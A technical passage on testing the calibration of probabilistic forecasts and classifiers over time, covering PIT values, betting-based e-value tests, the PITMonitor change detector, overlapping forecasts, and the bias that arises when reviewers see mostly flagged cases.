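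1. Set the first ten e-values to 1, because so few cases give unstable estimates.
2. Find the a and b that best fit all the PIT values so far, by maximum likelihood.
3. When the next PIT value arrives, take the height of the fitted curve at that value as the e-value.
4. Multiply it into the running product, reject if the product has reached 1/α, and otherwise return to step 2.

If the fit had produced a = b = 0.5, for example, the bet would have returned 0.69, 1.27 and 2.12 on the three demand days, for a product of 1.86. The steeper U gives a higher return for Wednesday's very extreme value than the two-level bet did.

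A second version replaces the beta curve with a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram that can take almost any shape. In simulations with 360 cases, it generally detected faults less often than the beta version. Both versions were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting a wrong spread and worse at detecting bias. Continuous checking therefore sacrifices little power to detect faults, provided the analyst stops at the first crossing. An analyst who looks only at the final product detects fewer faults than with an ordinary test. The simple product is also valid only for forecasts one step ahead.

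Because these bets depend on the order of the cases, they can reveal errors that a pooled test misses. Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations on about five years of data. For day-ahead forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin, the PIT histogram looked close to uniform, but the running product passed 10⁷ at the end of 2011, which is overwhelming evidence against the forecasts. The product then fell almost to zero because the bias changed direction while the bets were still on the old one. At Helgoland, temperature forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year, so the product rose in the first half of most years but not in the second.

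Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found the same thing with spread instead of bias. One of their models forecast US inflation a month ahead for 470 months from 1986. Its distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the errors largely cancelled. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole record gave a p-value of 0.97, although the running product had reached about 10⁴ during the 1990s. For the euro area, the full-sample p-value for the same type of model was 0.815, but the product stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about 10⁷, as inflation became much harder to predict and the forecasts didn't widen enough.

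The product can fall even when a system hasn't recovered. In the US case, it fell in the early 2000s although the forecasts were still wrong. The fitted curve had a hump and was low near 0 and 1, so the product shrank when PIT values began to land there.

### Bets that follow changing difficulty

Arnold and colleagues test whether each PIT value is uniform given all the earlier ones, so they test independence as well as uniformity. A sceptic betting against this hypothesis can therefore profit from either non-uniformity or dependence, but only with a bet suited to that kind of failure.

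Their own bets fit all past PIT values with equal weight. The demand forecaster uses the same distribution for ordinary and unsettled days, which alternate in spells of 50 days. Over many spells the PIT values are uniform, so the fitted curve flattens and the bets soon pay close to 1 whatever happens. These bets hardly use the dependence that remains between the PIT values.

A bet based on recent values does better. If most outcomes in the last five days fell outside their 50% intervals, the sceptic bets that the next one will too, and otherwise bets that it will fall inside. The bet multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1.3 if the guess is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Against a correct forecaster the guess is right half the time, so the bet is fair. Here, 72% of outcomes fall outside the interval on unsettled days and 72% fall inside on ordinary days. The guess is right about 64% of the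 time, including the first few days of each spell, when recent outcomes are misleading. Wealth reaches 20 after about 75 days on average, and after 1,000 days it is typically about 10¹⁷.

The window has to suit how long the spells last. If they lasted only five days, the same guess would be right 47% of the time and the sceptic would lose money. A sceptic who doesn't know how long they last can divide the initial stake among several bets, because an average of fair bets is fair. With half the stake on recent days and half on a curve fitted to the whole record, wealth reaches 20 once either half has grown 40-fold. This lengthens the wait in this example from 75 days to about 93, but the test now also responds well to lasting faults. Seeing which half made the money gives the operator a first clue about what is wrong.

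For a classifier, the sceptic can bet on right and wrong answers directly and so avoid the random draws of the randomised PIT. If the stated confidence is p and the sceptic's own estimate is q, the fair payoffs are

$$\frac{q}{p} \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p} \text{ for a wrong one}$$

Against the classifier that always gives 80%, the sceptic could set q to 90% if at most one of the last ten answers was wrong and to 70% otherwise. The payoffs for right and wrong answers are then 1.125 and 0.5 after a good run, and 0.875 and 1.5 after a bad one. With easy and hard blocks of 50 cases, wealth reaches 20 after about 100 cases on average. The same approach makes no money on average against a classifier that correctly gives 95% in easy blocks and 65% in hard ones, because the payoffs are calculated from its stated confidence and so remain fair.

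### PITMonitor

If an operator already knows that a system is somewhat miscalibrated and has allowed for it, a useful alarm is one that goes off when the miscalibration changes. Farran's PITMonitor, published in March 2026, tests the hypothesis that the PIT values are independent and keep the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, so a forecaster who has always understated the spread by a third raises no alarm. Arnold and colleagues' test would rightly reject that forecaster, because it tests whether the forecasts are correct.

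PITMonitor needs the outcome of each case, unlike monitors that use only a system's inputs and outputs. It processes each new PIT value in three steps.

**Ranks.** The monitor finds the rank R of the new value among all t values so far. If the distribution hasn't changed, the newest value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to t. A random draw V between 0 and 1 makes the rank continuous:

$$p_t = \frac{R_t - 1 + V_t}{t}$$

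Suppose the first four PIT values are 0.42, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.91. The last has rank 4, so a random draw of 0.6 gives p = (3 + 0.6)/4 = 0.9. Under the hypothesis, these p-values are uniform even if the PIT values are not.

**Histogram bets.** The payoff comes from a histogram of earlier p-values. Each of B bins starts with a count of 1, and the payoff for a bin is B times its share of the total count. With four bins and eight earlier p-values, the counts might be 2, 2, 3 and 5. A p-value of 0.9 would fall in the last bin, giving a payoff of 4 × 5/12 ≈ 1.67. The four payoffs average 1, so the bet is fair. If p-values start to cluster in certain bins after a change, the payoffs for those bins rise.

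**A mixture over start times.** Money staked from the first case would shrink during a long stable period and might have little left when a change came. Farran therefore spreads the initial unit over every possible start time, with 1/(τ(τ + 1)) reserved for a bet starting at case τ. The stakes are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. There is no need to track each bet separately, because the total M follows from the previous total and the newest payoff e:

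$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

Payoffs of 1, 0.8 and 1.33 in the first three cases give totals M_t of 0.5, 0.53 and 0.82. After case t, the unused stakes add up to 1/(t + 1). M_t plus these unused stakes is the wealth of someone who started with one unit and makes only fair bets, so Ville's inequality applies. If the alarm is raised when M_t reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

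After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change began. For each possible starting point, it compares two explanations of the p-values from there to the alarm, one in which all bins are equally likely and one in which their probabilities are unknown. The estimate is the starting point at which the second explanation has the greatest advantage over the first. An operator can use it to decide which past decisions to review.

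### How PITMonitor compared with older detectors

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 cases before and 2,500 after a change. A neural network trained on pre-change data predicted a normal distribution for each case. There were three kinds of change. An abrupt change affected all cases at once, a gradual one phased in over 500 cases, and a local one affected only part of the input space and expanded in three steps.

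The comparison covered all seven detectors in river, a software library for streaming data, and used their default settings. The table shows PITMonitor and three of those seven. A stream counts as detected only if the first alarm came after the change, and the detection delay is the mean number of cases between the change and that alarm.

| Detector | False alarm before the change | Detected: abrupt / gradual / local | Mean delay: abrupt / gradual / local |
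|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% / 0.4% / 0.4% | 1 / 6 / 70 |

For both PITMonitor and ADWIN, the detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, so each detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN adjusts the length of a window of recent data and looks for a change within it. It was clearly the better detector in this experiment, especially for local change.

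PITMonitor guarantees that the chance of a false alarm on an unchanged stream won't exceed 5%, however long the stream runs. Most of that risk comes early, when the stakes are largest. ADWIN limits false alarms within a single window but not across the whole stream, and the number of comparisons grows with the stream. If its false alarms continued at 0.9% per 2,500 cases, about 30% of unchanged streams would have had one by 100,000 cases.

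The older detectors also differ in that they track forecast errors, so they can raise an alarm when cases become harder even if the system widens its distributions correctly. Farran's changes made a fixed network's forecasts wrong, and tracking errors works well in that situation. A monitor based on PIT values should have the advantage when errors and the stated spread grow together, or when only the stated spread changes, but the experiment included neither kind of stream.

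The estimated time of change was off by an average of 1.2 cases for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For local changes the average error was 1,839 cases, because the method tends to find the strongest step rather than the first. In a separate check with three stages of increasing strength, the estimate was closer to the strongest stage than to the start of the change in 9,629 of 10,000 runs.

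### Late, brief and welcome changes

Farran lists several weaknesses, and the most serious for a long-running system is that PITMonitor becomes slower with age. Suppose that after a change all p-values fall evenly in half of 100 bins, and that the histogram was flat before. Farran's formula for the average payoff after n further cases, with m cases before the change, then becomes

$$1 + \frac{n}{100 + m + n}$$

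After 100 new cases, the average payoff is 1.037 if the change came at case 2,500, but only 1.001 if it came at case 100,000. The formula also overestimates the payoff because it assumes that the p-values stay in the same bins. Each new PIT value joins the group that later ones are ranked against, so the p-values gradually drift back towards uniformity and the evidence may fade before it reaches the threshold. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time to time. Restarting the whole monitor brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

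PITMonitor can also miss brief shifts, because its total has to grow over many cases before it causes an alarm, and the shift may end first. Farran recommends pairing it with a faster detector based on errors, though this weakens control over false alarms.

An alarm can also mean that calibration has improved. If an engineer corrects an overconfident system and leaves the monitor running, the correction may trigger an alarm. The monitor doesn't indicate whether calibration improved or worsened, but comparing the PIT histograms from before and after the estimated change does.

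The last weakness matters when difficulty recurs. PITMonitor's guarantee requires a stable period in which PIT values are independent, and Farran's streams were stable by design until the change. A system has no such period if its confidence doesn't follow daily or weekly changes in difficulty. The first hard spell after an easy one might set off an alarm, but once the record contains many spells of both kinds, the ranks are nearly uniform overall and the histogram flattens. Bets based on recent values are better suited to this fault.

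Small violations of the hypothesis also add up over a long run. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), which deals with AI systems that generate answers and check them repeatedly, contains a useful bound. Suppose no payoff exceeds M and the true distribution of each p-value differs from the assumed one by at most ε, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. The chance of a false alarm within T steps is then at most

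$$\alpha\,(1 + M\varepsilon)^T$$

With α = 5%, M = 2 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 6% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. After about 1,500 steps it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. This is the sequential form of the problem that led Valentin to add a tolerance to fixed-sample tests. The remedy is again to test whether a fault is larger than an acceptable size. Li's monitor for the graded system does this by betting only against a fall in average quality of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

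### Detection delay

For any of these tests, the detection delay is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the average growth in log wealth after the change, plus the time needed to recover earlier losses. Lowering α from 5% to 1% therefore lengthens the delay by about 54%. The size of the fault has a much larger effect. For small departures from uniformity, the best possible growth rate is proportional to the square of the departure, so a fault half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

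Li tested real and artificial changes to a grader, and the smaller changes took longer to detect. An artificial shift of 0.25 in the grades took a median of 120 items to detect on one dataset. A stricter prompt, which moved most average grades by between 0.04 and 0.15, took 370 items, and a new model version that moved them by at most 0.07 took 498. The monitor regraded a human-labelled item only once every five items, so even 498 items represent only about 100 observations. A classical detector, with its threshold set on 60 unchanged streams, detected the new version in only 8% of runs.

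More precise measurements also shorten the delay. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that monitors batches such as a week of production traffic. GLIDE combines a few human labels per batch with many automatic ones. This makes each batch's estimate more precise, so the alarm comes sooner without raising the permitted false-alarm rate. The false-alarm guarantee is approximate and needs enough labels in every batch. Xu's loan monitor also works in batches, multiplying together one factor for each month.

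Valentin tested a sequential monitor on a simulated robot that estimates its position from noisy distances to beacons. The robot drifted slightly in one direction, but its software assumed no drift, so the position estimates could become overconfident. The software represented each estimate as a cloud of 500 possible positions. At each step, the monitor projected the cloud onto a randomly chosen direction and checked whether the true position fell inside the central 90% interval. It then bet that coverage was below 90%, and raised an alarm if its accumulated betting score reached 20.

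| Drift | Runs with an alarm within 500 steps | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Alarms became more frequent and came earlier as the drift grew, as they should, but the monitor raised no alarm in 11 of the 20 runs with the largest drift. The runs in the first row had no alarms, which Valentin reads as agreement with the false-alarm limit. But the robot was drifting in those runs too, so they don't measure how often a faultless system sets off the monitor. Even if they did, 20 runs without an alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

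One likely reason for the missed runs is that the monitor used a fixed bet, which compares 90% coverage with a single lower value chosen beforehand. If that value were 80%, for example, the bet would multiply the sceptic's wealth by 0.89 when the position was inside the interval and by 2 when it was outside. Wealth would then grow only if true coverage was below about 85%. At 87%, the position estimates would be overconfident, but the sceptic's wealth would still shrink in the long run. Valentin acknowledges that a badly chosen alternative can delay or prevent detection. Dividing the stake among several values, such as 70%, 80% and 88%, would reduce that risk, but the monitor would respond somewhat more slowly to each.

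The same kind of bet was more informative for Valentin's weather forecasts, which had passed the one-sided folded test over the full year. The running product for the 90% interval rose above 20 sometime between days 100 and 150, after a run of outcomes outside their intervals, then fell as later outcomes were inside theirs.

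## Overlapping forecasts and other innocent causes of dependence

PIT values can be dependent even when every forecast was as good as possible. The independence theorem assumes that the forecaster knows each outcome before issuing the next forecast, but many deployed systems issue new forecasts before learning the outcomes of earlier ones.

### Surprises that neighbouring forecasts share

Suppose the demand forecaster still issues a forecast every day, but for demand ten days ahead. Demand changes unpredictably each day, with a standard deviation of 6 MW. The ideal forecast is then a bell curve centred on today's demand, with a standard deviation of 6√10 ≈ 19 MW. The error in today's forecast will be the sum of the next ten daily changes, and the error in tomorrow's will include nine of them. A heatwave that pushes demand above one forecast will therefore push it above the neighbouring forecasts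 too.

The errors of forecasts issued k days apart have correlation ρ = 1 − k/10. If the errors are normally distributed, the raw PIT values have correlation (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

| Days between forecasts | Raw PIT values | Folded PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

The faulty forecaster that ignored the difference between ordinary and unsettled days had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.25 in its folded values. This ideal forecaster has 0.70, so an analyst who ignored the overlap would judge the ideal forecaster much worse than the faulty one.

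Overlapping forecasts also make uniformity tests reject too often. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit for 365 independent values is 0.071. With these overlapping forecasts, the gap at the middle of the scale alone exceeds that limit about 32% of the time, so the test rejects an ideal forecaster in roughly a third of years or more.

*Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments* (Knüppel, 2011) describes the same problem for central banks. If inflation in July turns out much higher than the January forecast, inflation in August will probably be well above the February forecast. In general, the errors of ideal forecasts made h steps ahead can be correlated up to h − 1 steps apart, but no further.

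### Three ways to allow for overlap

That cut-off suggests the first remedy, which is to expect forecasts to account only for outcomes that were already known. Under Arnold and colleagues' definition of calibration at lag h, each PIT value must be uniform given the PIT values from at least h steps earlier, but it may depend on more recent ones. For the ten-day forecasts, an analyst can therefore test the folded values for autocorrelation at lags of ten days or more. Knüppel remarked in 2011 that apparently nobody did this in practice.

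The overlap still makes those autocorrelations noisier. In this example, their standard errors are roughly 2.5 times the usual 1/√N for raw values and 1.7 times for folded ones. The test also can't detect short hard spells, because a spell of three days will leave almost no pattern at lag ten, although a hard season will leave one.

The second remedy is to split the stream into ten sequences. The first contains forecasts 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the second contains 2, 12, 22 and so on. Within each sequence, ideal forecasts have independent PIT values, so the ordinary tests apply. But a year of data gives each sequence only 36 or 37 values. If the analyst keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5% by testing each sequence at the 0.5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit rises to about 0.29. The forecaster who states a standard deviation of 20 MW when the true value is 30 MW produces a gap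 of 0.10, or 0.19 after folding, and would usually pass.

Splitting is also necessary for tests built from e-values (returns on bets against the forecaster). Suppose a sceptic bets that each outcome will fall on the same side of its forecast median as the previous day's outcome did. The bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the guess is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong. Against the ideal ten-day forecaster, the guess is right 86% of the time, and the sceptic's wealth typically reaches 20 times the initial stake within two weeks. The bet is unfair because the sceptic has seen nine of the ten surprises, none of which the forecaster had seen when making the forecast.

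Arnold and colleagues therefore run a separate series of bets on each of the h sequences and average the results. The average is a valid e-value at any date fixed beforehand. An analyst who watches it continuously needs a stricter rule, because stopping when one sequence looks striking may use information from the others. The analyst then averages the highest value each sequence has reached so far, and rejects when this average reaches e ln(h)/α, where e ≈ 2.718. For ten-day forecasts at the 5% level, the threshold is about 125 instead of 20.

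The third remedy keeps all the data together and corrects the variance. Knüppel rescales the PIT values so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 if uniform. The test compares the averages of their first four powers with 0, 1, 0 and 1.8, the values expected under uniformity. It assesses the differences using a long-run variance, which adds the covariances between neighbouring values to the ordinary variance. In the ten-day example, the long-run variance of the PIT values is nearly ten times the ordinary one, so a year of overlapping forecasts estimates the average PIT value about as precisely as 37 independent forecasts.

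In Knüppel's simulations, the recommended version of this test had a false-alarm rate of at most 7.3% at a nominal 5%. Applying the same idea to PIT values converted to a bell curve, as in Berkowitz's test, gave false-alarm rates between 13% and 35% with 200 cases. But the correction can't recover the information lost to overlap. With 50 strongly dependent values, the best of the tests detected a forecast mean that was wrong by half a standard deviation only 11% of the time.

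Correcting the variance for dependence makes a test of uniformity valid, but it treats all dependence as harmless. An analyst who wants to know whether confidence follows difficulty still has to look for dependence at lag h and beyond.

### Inflation up to a year ahead

Grob and colleagues used the splitting method in their August 2026 study of inflation forecasts. They forecast annual consumer price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They used nine models, ranging from a no-change forecast to systems using about 20 economic series. They first trained the models on 40% of each record, then re-estimated them every month as new data arrived. The one-month tests covered 470 forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, up to April 2025.

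The table gives the highest e-value for two of the models. The autoregression predicts the next change in inflation from the last one. The Bayesian model predicts all the economic series together, and the table shows the version that did worst in the tests.

| Model and economy | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, United States | 18,200 | 78 | 32 | 6 |
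| Autoregression, euro area | 200 | 110 | 200 | 205,000 |
| Autoregression, Switzerland | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian model, United States | 6 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| Bayesian model, Switzerland | 20,000 | 3 | 274 | 39,300 |
| Threshold for rejection at the 1% level | 100 | 299 | 487 | 675 |

At horizons above one month, a value above the threshold is enough to reject, but the formal rule may still reject when the value is below it. That rule averages the peaks of the separate sequences, and this average can be higher than the peak of the sequences' average.

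The Bayesian model's distributions were too narrow. Most of the evidence for this came from the financial crisis of 2008–2009 in the United States and from the inflation surge of 2021–2022 in the euro area. Overlap can't explain these results, since the test used only outcomes known when each forecast was made. The model's confidence failed to follow the difficulty of forecasting. At longer horizons, this may be partly because the model adds up forecasts of monthly changes and treats their errors as independent. If those errors tend to go in the same direction, their sum varies more than the model predicts.

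Grob and colleagues also ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on eight of the nine models, without correcting for overlap. For the American no-change forecast, it gave p-values of 0.001 at six months and 0.003 at twelve, while the e-values peaked at only 152 and 40. The authors attribute the disagreement to the weakness of their own test at long horizons. That is plausible, because at twelve months each sequence has fewer than 40 forecasts. But overlap also makes small p-values much more common for good forecasts, so these two are weaker evidence than they look. (For the American one-month forecasts that seemed uniform over the full record, the text of the study gives a p-value of 0.97 and its table gives 0.097. Neither would reject at the 5% level.)

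### Repeated forecasts of one event

Forecasts overlap completely when a system keeps revising its forecast of a single event. An AI forecaster might estimate the chance that a law will pass by December and update the estimate whenever there is news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test set of this kind from the forecasting site Metaculus, with 1,613 news items for 203 questions. That is about eight forecasts per question, but each question has only one outcome. If the event doesn't happen, eight forecasts of 70% all miss together, and a test that treated them as separate cases would count them as a run of errors.

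The simplest solution is to keep one forecast per question, such as the one made 30 days after the question opened. This discards the updates, which are interesting in themselves. Yuan and colleagues compared the updates of small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, with those of the Metaculus crowd and found that the models tended to change their forecasts too little.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) presents a way to use every forecast. If a system updates consistently, nobody can predict from its past forecasts which way the next one will move, so the average of all possible next forecasts equals the present forecast. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and "measure-valued" means that each item in the sequence is a whole distribution instead of a number.

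So a random draw from the next forecast has, on average, the same distribution as a draw from the present one. Wilkinson and Ferro draw a value from the next forecast, treat it as the outcome, and calculate its PIT value in the present forecast. They call this a synthetic PIT value. They compare only the last forecast with the real outcome. The table shows three forecasts of Friday's peak demand.

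| Forecast made on | Mean (MW) | Standard deviation (MW) | Compared with | z | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 500 | 20 | 522, drawn from Wednesday's forecast | 1.1 | 0.864 |
| Wednesday | 510 | 16 | 502, drawn from Thursday's forecast | −0.5 | 0.309 |
| Thursday | 506 | 10 | 512, the actual demand | 0.6 | 0.726 |

If each forecast is correct given all the earlier ones, the three values are independent and uniform, and the ordinary tests apply. For yes-or-no questions, the calculation uses the randomised PIT.

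The random draws make some faults hard to detect. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster moves only halfway from the last forecast to the best available one, so each revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction. If the outcome is the sum of ten surprises and the first is one standard deviation above average, the next synthetic PIT value averages 0.524 instead of 0.5. Detecting that difference would take a great many questions. Testing the revisions of the forecast mean directly works far better, because their autocorrelation is about 0.5.

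Synthetic values are more useful when the fault is in the spread. In another example, the forecaster gets every mean right but states twice the true standard deviation. Revisions of the mean then look perfect, but the PIT values cluster in the middle. Most of the evidence comes from the later forecasts. The standard deviation on the bell-curve scale should be 1, but it is 0.96 for the first of ten forecasts, 0.79 for the ninth and 0.5 for the last.

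Wilkinson and Ferro stress that the test mainly checks whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Replacing the outcome with an unrelated one would change only the last PIT value. A system that stayed at 60% regardless of the news would also have uniform synthetic values, so the test can't detect the most extreme form of the sluggishness that Yuan and colleagues looked for. An operator should also test the final forecasts separately, with one PIT value per question.

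### Models that never see outcomes

Many deployed models are frozen, meaning their parameters no longer change after training. A frozen model can still receive recent outcomes as input, but often doesn't. The insurer's classifier, for instance, may receive each claim but never the clerk's decision.

A frozen model can use its inputs perfectly and still fail a test of independence. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that the PIT value of an ideal forecast is independent of everything in the forecast's information set. A frozen model's information set contains its inputs but not the earlier outcomes, so its PIT values need not be independent of one another. Wu and Griffin expect independence only from one-step-ahead forecasts that use all available information.

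If no input distinguishes easy blocks from hard ones, 80% is the best confidence the classifier can give each claim from its inputs. A test on 1,000 outcomes will still almost certainly reject independence. A forecaster that received feedback could have recognized a hard block from a run of errors, but this model received none.

The rejection may not reflect a flaw in the model. In that case, retraining it on the same inputs would not help, and ranking it below a competitor that receives the clerk's verdicts would be unfair.

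The other reading concerns the deployed system, which includes the people and software around the model. If the insurer has the verdicts, a small program could use them to replace the 80% with 90% when at most one of the last ten answers was wrong, and with 70% otherwise. The Brier score would fall from 0.16 to about 0.151, which is two-fifths of the improvement from knowing the blocks perfectly. With the 75% threshold for accepting labels, the insurer's expected gain over 1,000 claims would rise from 200 units to about 290, compared with 400 for perfect knowledge. These figures assume that each claim's verdict arrives before the next claim.

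Both readings are correct, and an operator needs both. The second matters more in deployment, because a user who relies on a stated confidence of 80% in a hard block loses money regardless of who is to blame. But it applies only to outcomes that arrive in time. If outcomes take ten cases to arrive, the operator should test at lags of ten or more, where the autocorrelation of the outcomes starts at 0.084.

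### Errors from a small reference sample

The PIT formula requires a cumulative distribution, but some systems supply only a sample. For example, a bank might compare each day's loss with its losses on 252 earlier days, about one trading year, and record the percentile. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) shows that these percentiles can fail a uniformity test even when nothing has changed.

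A sample of 252 days only approximates the true distribution. If it contains too few large losses, every later loss will get a percentile that is slightly too high. Because all the percentiles share this error, collecting more of them doesn't average it out. With m new cases and n reference cases, the typical gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test grows from √(1/m) to √(1/m + 1/n), as in a comparison of two samples. The table applies the large-sample formula to a reference sample of 252.

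| New cases | False rejections at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9% |
| 252 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

The correction multiplies the usual limit by √(1 + m/n). With 252 cases in each sample, the limit rises from 0.086 to 0.121.

The problem largely disappears if each case has its own independent reference sample, because the samples' errors then average out. In weather forecasting, for example, each forecast can be a fresh set of simulated outcomes.

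Rolling windows are harder to deal with. If the bank always uses the latest 252 days, each loss gets a percentile and then joins the reference sample for the next 252. This makes the percentiles dependent and their overall distribution too regular. In Lis's simulations, once there were about as many new cases as days in the window, the test results had practically no relation to those from exact PIT values. An analyst can find suitable limits by simulating the whole procedure on data whose distribution doesn't change. PITMonitor avoids the problem by ranking each new value among all the earlier ones.

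### The order of the cases

Sorting cases by the date their outcomes became known can create dependence even when the forecasts are ideal. Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within a year, and 30 of them happen. Those 30 questions resolve when their events happen, while the other 70 stay open until the deadline. Sorted by resolution date, the log contains 30 events followed by 70 non-events, which gives a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.96. This order depends on the outcomes, which violates an assumption of the independence theorem.

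Sorting by forecast date avoids this. But if many questions were open at once, their forecasts still overlap, so the analyst should compare each forecast only with outcomes that were known when the system made it.

When a log mixes several users, two of them may submit the same case, so that one outcome appears twice in a row. If this happens to every case, half of all neighbouring pairs are duplicates, and even ideal continuous forecasts have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5. Keeping one forecast per outcome removes the duplicates.

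Mixing users in one log can also make a difference between them look like a change over time. Suppose the 80% classifier is right on 95% of one user's cases and 65% of another's, and the two take turns submitting batches of 50. The log is identical to the stream of easy and hard blocks. Separating the users removes the dependence and leaves a constant 15-point error for each user that ordinary recalibration can fix.

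Combining users' cases in one log can also hide dependence. If ten users with separate easy and hard spells submit cases in strict rotation, neighbouring cases always come from different users. The lag-one autocorrelation of the combined log can then be zero even though each user's stream is strongly dependent. An operator who knows which user submitted each case should therefore test the streams separately, with a stricter limit for each.

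## Missing and selected outcomes

Computing a PIT value requires an outcome, and many AI monitors rarely get one. If a safety classifier lets a prompt through, for example, usually nobody checks whether the prompt was harmless. In other systems, reviewers look mainly at the cases the system flagged. Increasingly, another AI model supplies the labels, and that model also makes mistakes.

### When reviewers see mostly flagged cases

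Suppose a monitor assigns each of an AI agent's actions either a 30% or a 1% probability of breaking a rule, and flags those at 30%. Reviewers check every flagged action and a random 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 |
| Violations predicted | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Violations that occur | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Actions reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
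| Violations predicted among reviewed actions | 600 | 10 | 610 |
| Violations found (typical) | 400 | 12 | 412 |

Over the whole stream, the monitor predicts exactly as many violations as occur, but among the reviewed actions it predicts about 50% more than the reviewers find. If an operator scaled down all the monitor's probabilities to match the reviewers' findings, this would correct the probabilities for flagged actions. But it would also lower the probabilities for unflagged actions, which account for three-quarters of all violations, from 1% to about 0.7%, further below the true rate of 1.2%.

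The randomised PIT values are misleading in the same way. The largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 0.066 for the reviewed actions, well above the 5% limit of 0.025, but it would be only about 0.002 for the whole stream.

The standard correction weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of review. If πᵢ is that chance and uᵢ the PIT value, the estimated share of PIT values at or below t is

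$$\hat F(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}(u_i \le t)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where the indicator is 1 if uᵢ ≤ t and 0 otherwise. A flagged action has weight 1, while a reviewed action from the rest has weight 100 because it also stands for 99 that nobody checked. The estimated number of violations is then 400 + 100 × 12 = 1,600, which is correct.

However, the estimate has a much higher variance. Finding one more or one fewer violation among the unflagged actions changes it by 100, so its standard error is about 345, compared with 39 if reviewers checked everything. The 3,000 reviews are only as informative as about 1,040 equally weighted ones, which raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit to roughly 0.042. Reviewing 5% of the unflagged actions would reduce the standard error to about 155.

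Some analysts cap the weights instead. *StruMPL* (2026), a method for images in which only some pixels have labels, caps them at 10. Capping reduces the variance but brings back part of the bias. With a cap of 10, the monitor would still seem to overstate the risk, with an average prediction of 5.8% against an observed rate of 4.3%.

Reviewers can check each stated probability separately without weights, as long as they choose cases only by that probability or at random. The 20% violation rate among actions given a 30% probability therefore needs no correction. The problem is harder if the choice of cases also depends on the outcome. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 100,000 actions a 1% probability of being violations, and that reviewers check only those that users complain about. If users complain about half of the 1,000 violations and 0.5% of the harmless actions, reviewers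 see 500 violations and 495 harmless actions. About 50% of the reviewed actions are then violations, even though 1% was correct for the full set.

Correct weights would also fix this, but the operator would need to know how likely users are to complain about violations and about harmless actions. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to estimate when analysts observe only some of the factors that affected selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated selective testing for heart attacks and found that weighting by the observed input alone left the error it was meant to correct unchanged. A random sample avoids this difficulty because the operator sets the chance of review.

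### Gaps in the sequence

Random review weakens tests of independence because it separates neighbouring cases. If clerks check a random 1% of 100,000 claims from the classifier that always gives 80% confidence, with easy and hard blocks of 50 cases, consecutive checked claims are about 100 apart on average. Their outcomes have a correlation of about 0.003, compared with 0.135 for true neighbours, so a lag-one test would need nearly a million checked claims to detect it reliably.

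The clerks could instead check 20 randomly placed runs of 50 consecutive claims. This takes the same amount of work but keeps neighbouring claims together. The dispersion test of block counts described earlier would then typically give a total of 64, above its 5% limit of 31. It therefore makes sense to review at least part of the sample in runs.

### Tests that use scores without outcomes

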